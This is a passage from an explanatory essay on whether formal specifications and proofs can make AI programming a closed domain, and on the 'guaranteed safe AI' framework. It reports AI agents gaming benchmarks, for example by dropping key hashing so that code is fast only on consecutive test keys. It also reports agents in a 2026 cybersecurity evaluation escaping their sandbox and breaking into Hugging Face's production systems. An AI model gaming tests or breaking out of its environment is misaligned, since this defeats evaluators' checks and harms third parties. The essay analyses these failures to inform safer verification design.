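This is true if the proof covers only the benchmark's values. But Liu and colleagues used tests, not a proof, and a fairly ordinary formal specification would have ruled out the trick. The example specification in their paper already requires that reading a key return the last value written to it. An attempt to prove this for every 100-byte value, the size in that example, would have failed, because there are 2⁸⁰⁰ such values but only 2¹²⁸ seeds of 16 bytes. For any key, almost none of the values can be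 reproduced from a seed. The specifier would not have needed to know why people store data. The example is therefore better evidence for checking all inputs than for the view that specifications always miss what matters.

Lao and Trummer prove a requirement of this kind. In their system, two different databases may never have the same stored form, so the program cannot discard information. However, a program could meet this requirement and still store the answers to expected queries alongside the data. To keep the comparison with other databases fair, they added a separate policy against this and inspected the code themselves. But a company that runs the same report every day on data that never changes might want stored answers.

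The simple requirement for a key-value store has gaps too. A program that keeps everything in memory returns the last value written, but only until the power fails. Losing the data is normal for a temporary cache but would be a disaster for a bank's records, so the specifier has to find out which the user is building.

### Could programming become a closed domain?

If people supply a formal specification, the rest of the work may look like a puzzle with a checkable answer. An AI system might then write excellent programs without modelling people or the world, much as a chess program needs only the rules of chess. This would be attractive for safety, because a system with little information about people would be less able to manipulate them.

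The closest published claims are narrower. Dijkstra meant his "firewall" for human programmers. Krentsel and colleagues accept that both gaps can close in bounded cases, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must output (x + y) mod 256. The specifier can state this requirement exactly, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Their claim covers only that property, because the circuit's timing, power use and heat tolerance would each need a larger model.

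Searching for a proof is nearly a closed problem. So is programming when users would be equally happy with any program that satisfies the specification. But users usually care which program they get, because they want one that is fast, easy to maintain and unlikely to do something strange in cases nobody mentioned.

The specifier could give the AI system a score to maximise as well as a theorem to prove. The agents that improved lean-zip worked this way, with a proof to protect the data and benchmarks to measure speed. The agent would not need to know why speed matters. But the benchmark has to represent the files people actually compress, so whoever chooses it is modelling the world, and agents are good at exploiting a poor choice. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, the keys in the test data were consecutive whole numbers. The agent removed the step that spreads keys evenly through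 memory and used each key directly as a position. This was fast on the test data but would have returned wrong results for most other kinds of key. A proof covering all keys would have ruled that out, but it would still have allowed a correct program that was fast only on the benchmark, like the ones that slowed down in Lao and Trummer's study.

Formal specification can therefore make parts of programming closed, and larger parts if the specifier does more work. It does not remove knowledge that an AI system already has, and today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them a theorem to prove. Giving a system a narrow task also does not confine it to that task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Krentsel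 and colleagues say the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, while an investigation by the evaluator METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a list of answers, but people still have to protect the checker and the specification. Lao and Trummer do this by running the checks in isolation, with files that the agents can read but not change.

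### Three ways to divide the work

How much an AI system needs to know about people depends on who writes the specification and who validates it.

| Arrangement | Who models users and the world | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| People write and validate the specification | Mostly people, though the AI system still chooses among programs | What they want, and whether the formal text says it |
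| AI drafts the specification and people validate it | Both | Whether somebody else's text is right, and what it leaves out |
| AI writes and validates the specification | Mostly the AI system | Whether to trust the system, and whether the results are acceptable |

In GenDB-V, an example of the first arrangement, people defined SQL and the agents could not weaken the definition. This arrangement gives an AI system the least reason to model its users, but it requires the most from people, who have to know both the domain and the formal language. For SQL, writing the definition is worth the effort because so many programs can share it.

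In the second arrangement, the AI system has to model its users well enough to guess what they mean. Councilman and colleagues try to make the guess easy to check. Their tool works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers, and states the request in a formal language that resembles English. The user confirms the statement, and a verifier compares it with the program. On 21 tasks, the verifier verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure the verifier's performance, not how often users notice that a statement is wrong.

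Users also have to notice what is absent. Someone who asks for "a file at /some/path" may not think about who should own it or who may read it, and a draft specification that omits both may look complete. The Computing Research Association's *Beyond Code* (2026) therefore recommends research on tools that question users about their intentions and bring out hidden assumptions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes that an AI system report ambiguities and contradictions, that a person approve the specification, and that evidence from the running system lead to revisions. This plan is sensible, but approval is worth little if reviewers tend to accept what they see, as participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did.

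In the third arrangement, no person needs to understand the specification, so the AI system has to predict what people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues compare this to building a "human simulator" for the task, which they consider an open challenge. People can still try the program and reject it. That check may be enough for a photo viewer, but it is much less adequate for a system whose worst failures are rare or irreversible.

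The AI system therefore has to know the most about people in the arrangement where they do the least work. Someone who wants to use formal specification to keep AI systems ignorant of people has to choose the first arrangement and pay human specifiers. Current models are getting better at writing specifications, which makes the other two arrangements cheaper and more tempting.

### Guaranteed safe AI

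Some researchers want to apply the same method to the effects of AI systems on the world, as well as to programs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification, given the world model.

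The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In the Jackson/Zave framework, the world model is the domain knowledge D and the safety specification belongs to the requirements R. The proposal therefore still relies on assumptions about the world, but it requires somebody to write them down so that others can examine them.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, but the largest public results that resemble it concern software. The proofs about Signal, the 123 open-source libraries and GenDB-V all combine an explicit model of the environment, a specification and a proof checker. They show that AI systems can now produce proofs at the scale the framework requires. They are weaker evidence about world models, because a processor or a database is far easier to describe than a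 power grid or a city. They also verify ordinary programs rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

Andrew Dickson made the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model. He argued that the most serious threats from AI involve biology, people and societies, which are too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure their current state accurately enough to start the calculation.

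Supporters reply that they do not promise certainty about the world or need a detailed model of everything. Engineers already design bridges without simulating every atom. A model can also use deliberately cautious estimates. Suppose engineers don't know exactly how far a vehicle travels after it starts braking, but are confident that the distance is between 30 and 60 metres. If they prove that the vehicle always starts braking at least 60 metres from any obstacle, they don't need the exact figure.

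This answer is good when engineers know which quantities matter but not their values, and less convincing when they have left something out. The range of 30 to 60 metres might come from tests on dry and wet roads and be wrong on ice. Supporters can add a monitor that compares the world with the model and hands control to a simpler system when the two differ. That would help with a delivery robot, which can usually stop, but much less with an AI system that designs a drug or advises a government, because the harm may appear too late for anyone to intervene.

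Another suggestion is to learn the world model from data. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people would still have to check any learned world model against reality. If the model consists of millions of learned numbers, people would also lose one of the main benefits of writing a specification, which is that they can read it and object.

Safety specifications raise a different difficulty, because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. But the supporters don't have to formalise everything people want if a narrower rule prevents the worst outcomes, just as the no-crash proofs were useful without defining what each library was for. For a power grid, engineers could state and check a rule that no line carries more current than it can bear. A controller that switched off the whole grid would satisfy that rule, so they would also need a requirement to keep supplying electricity, and somebody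 would have to decide which customers lose power first when there isn't enough for everyone.
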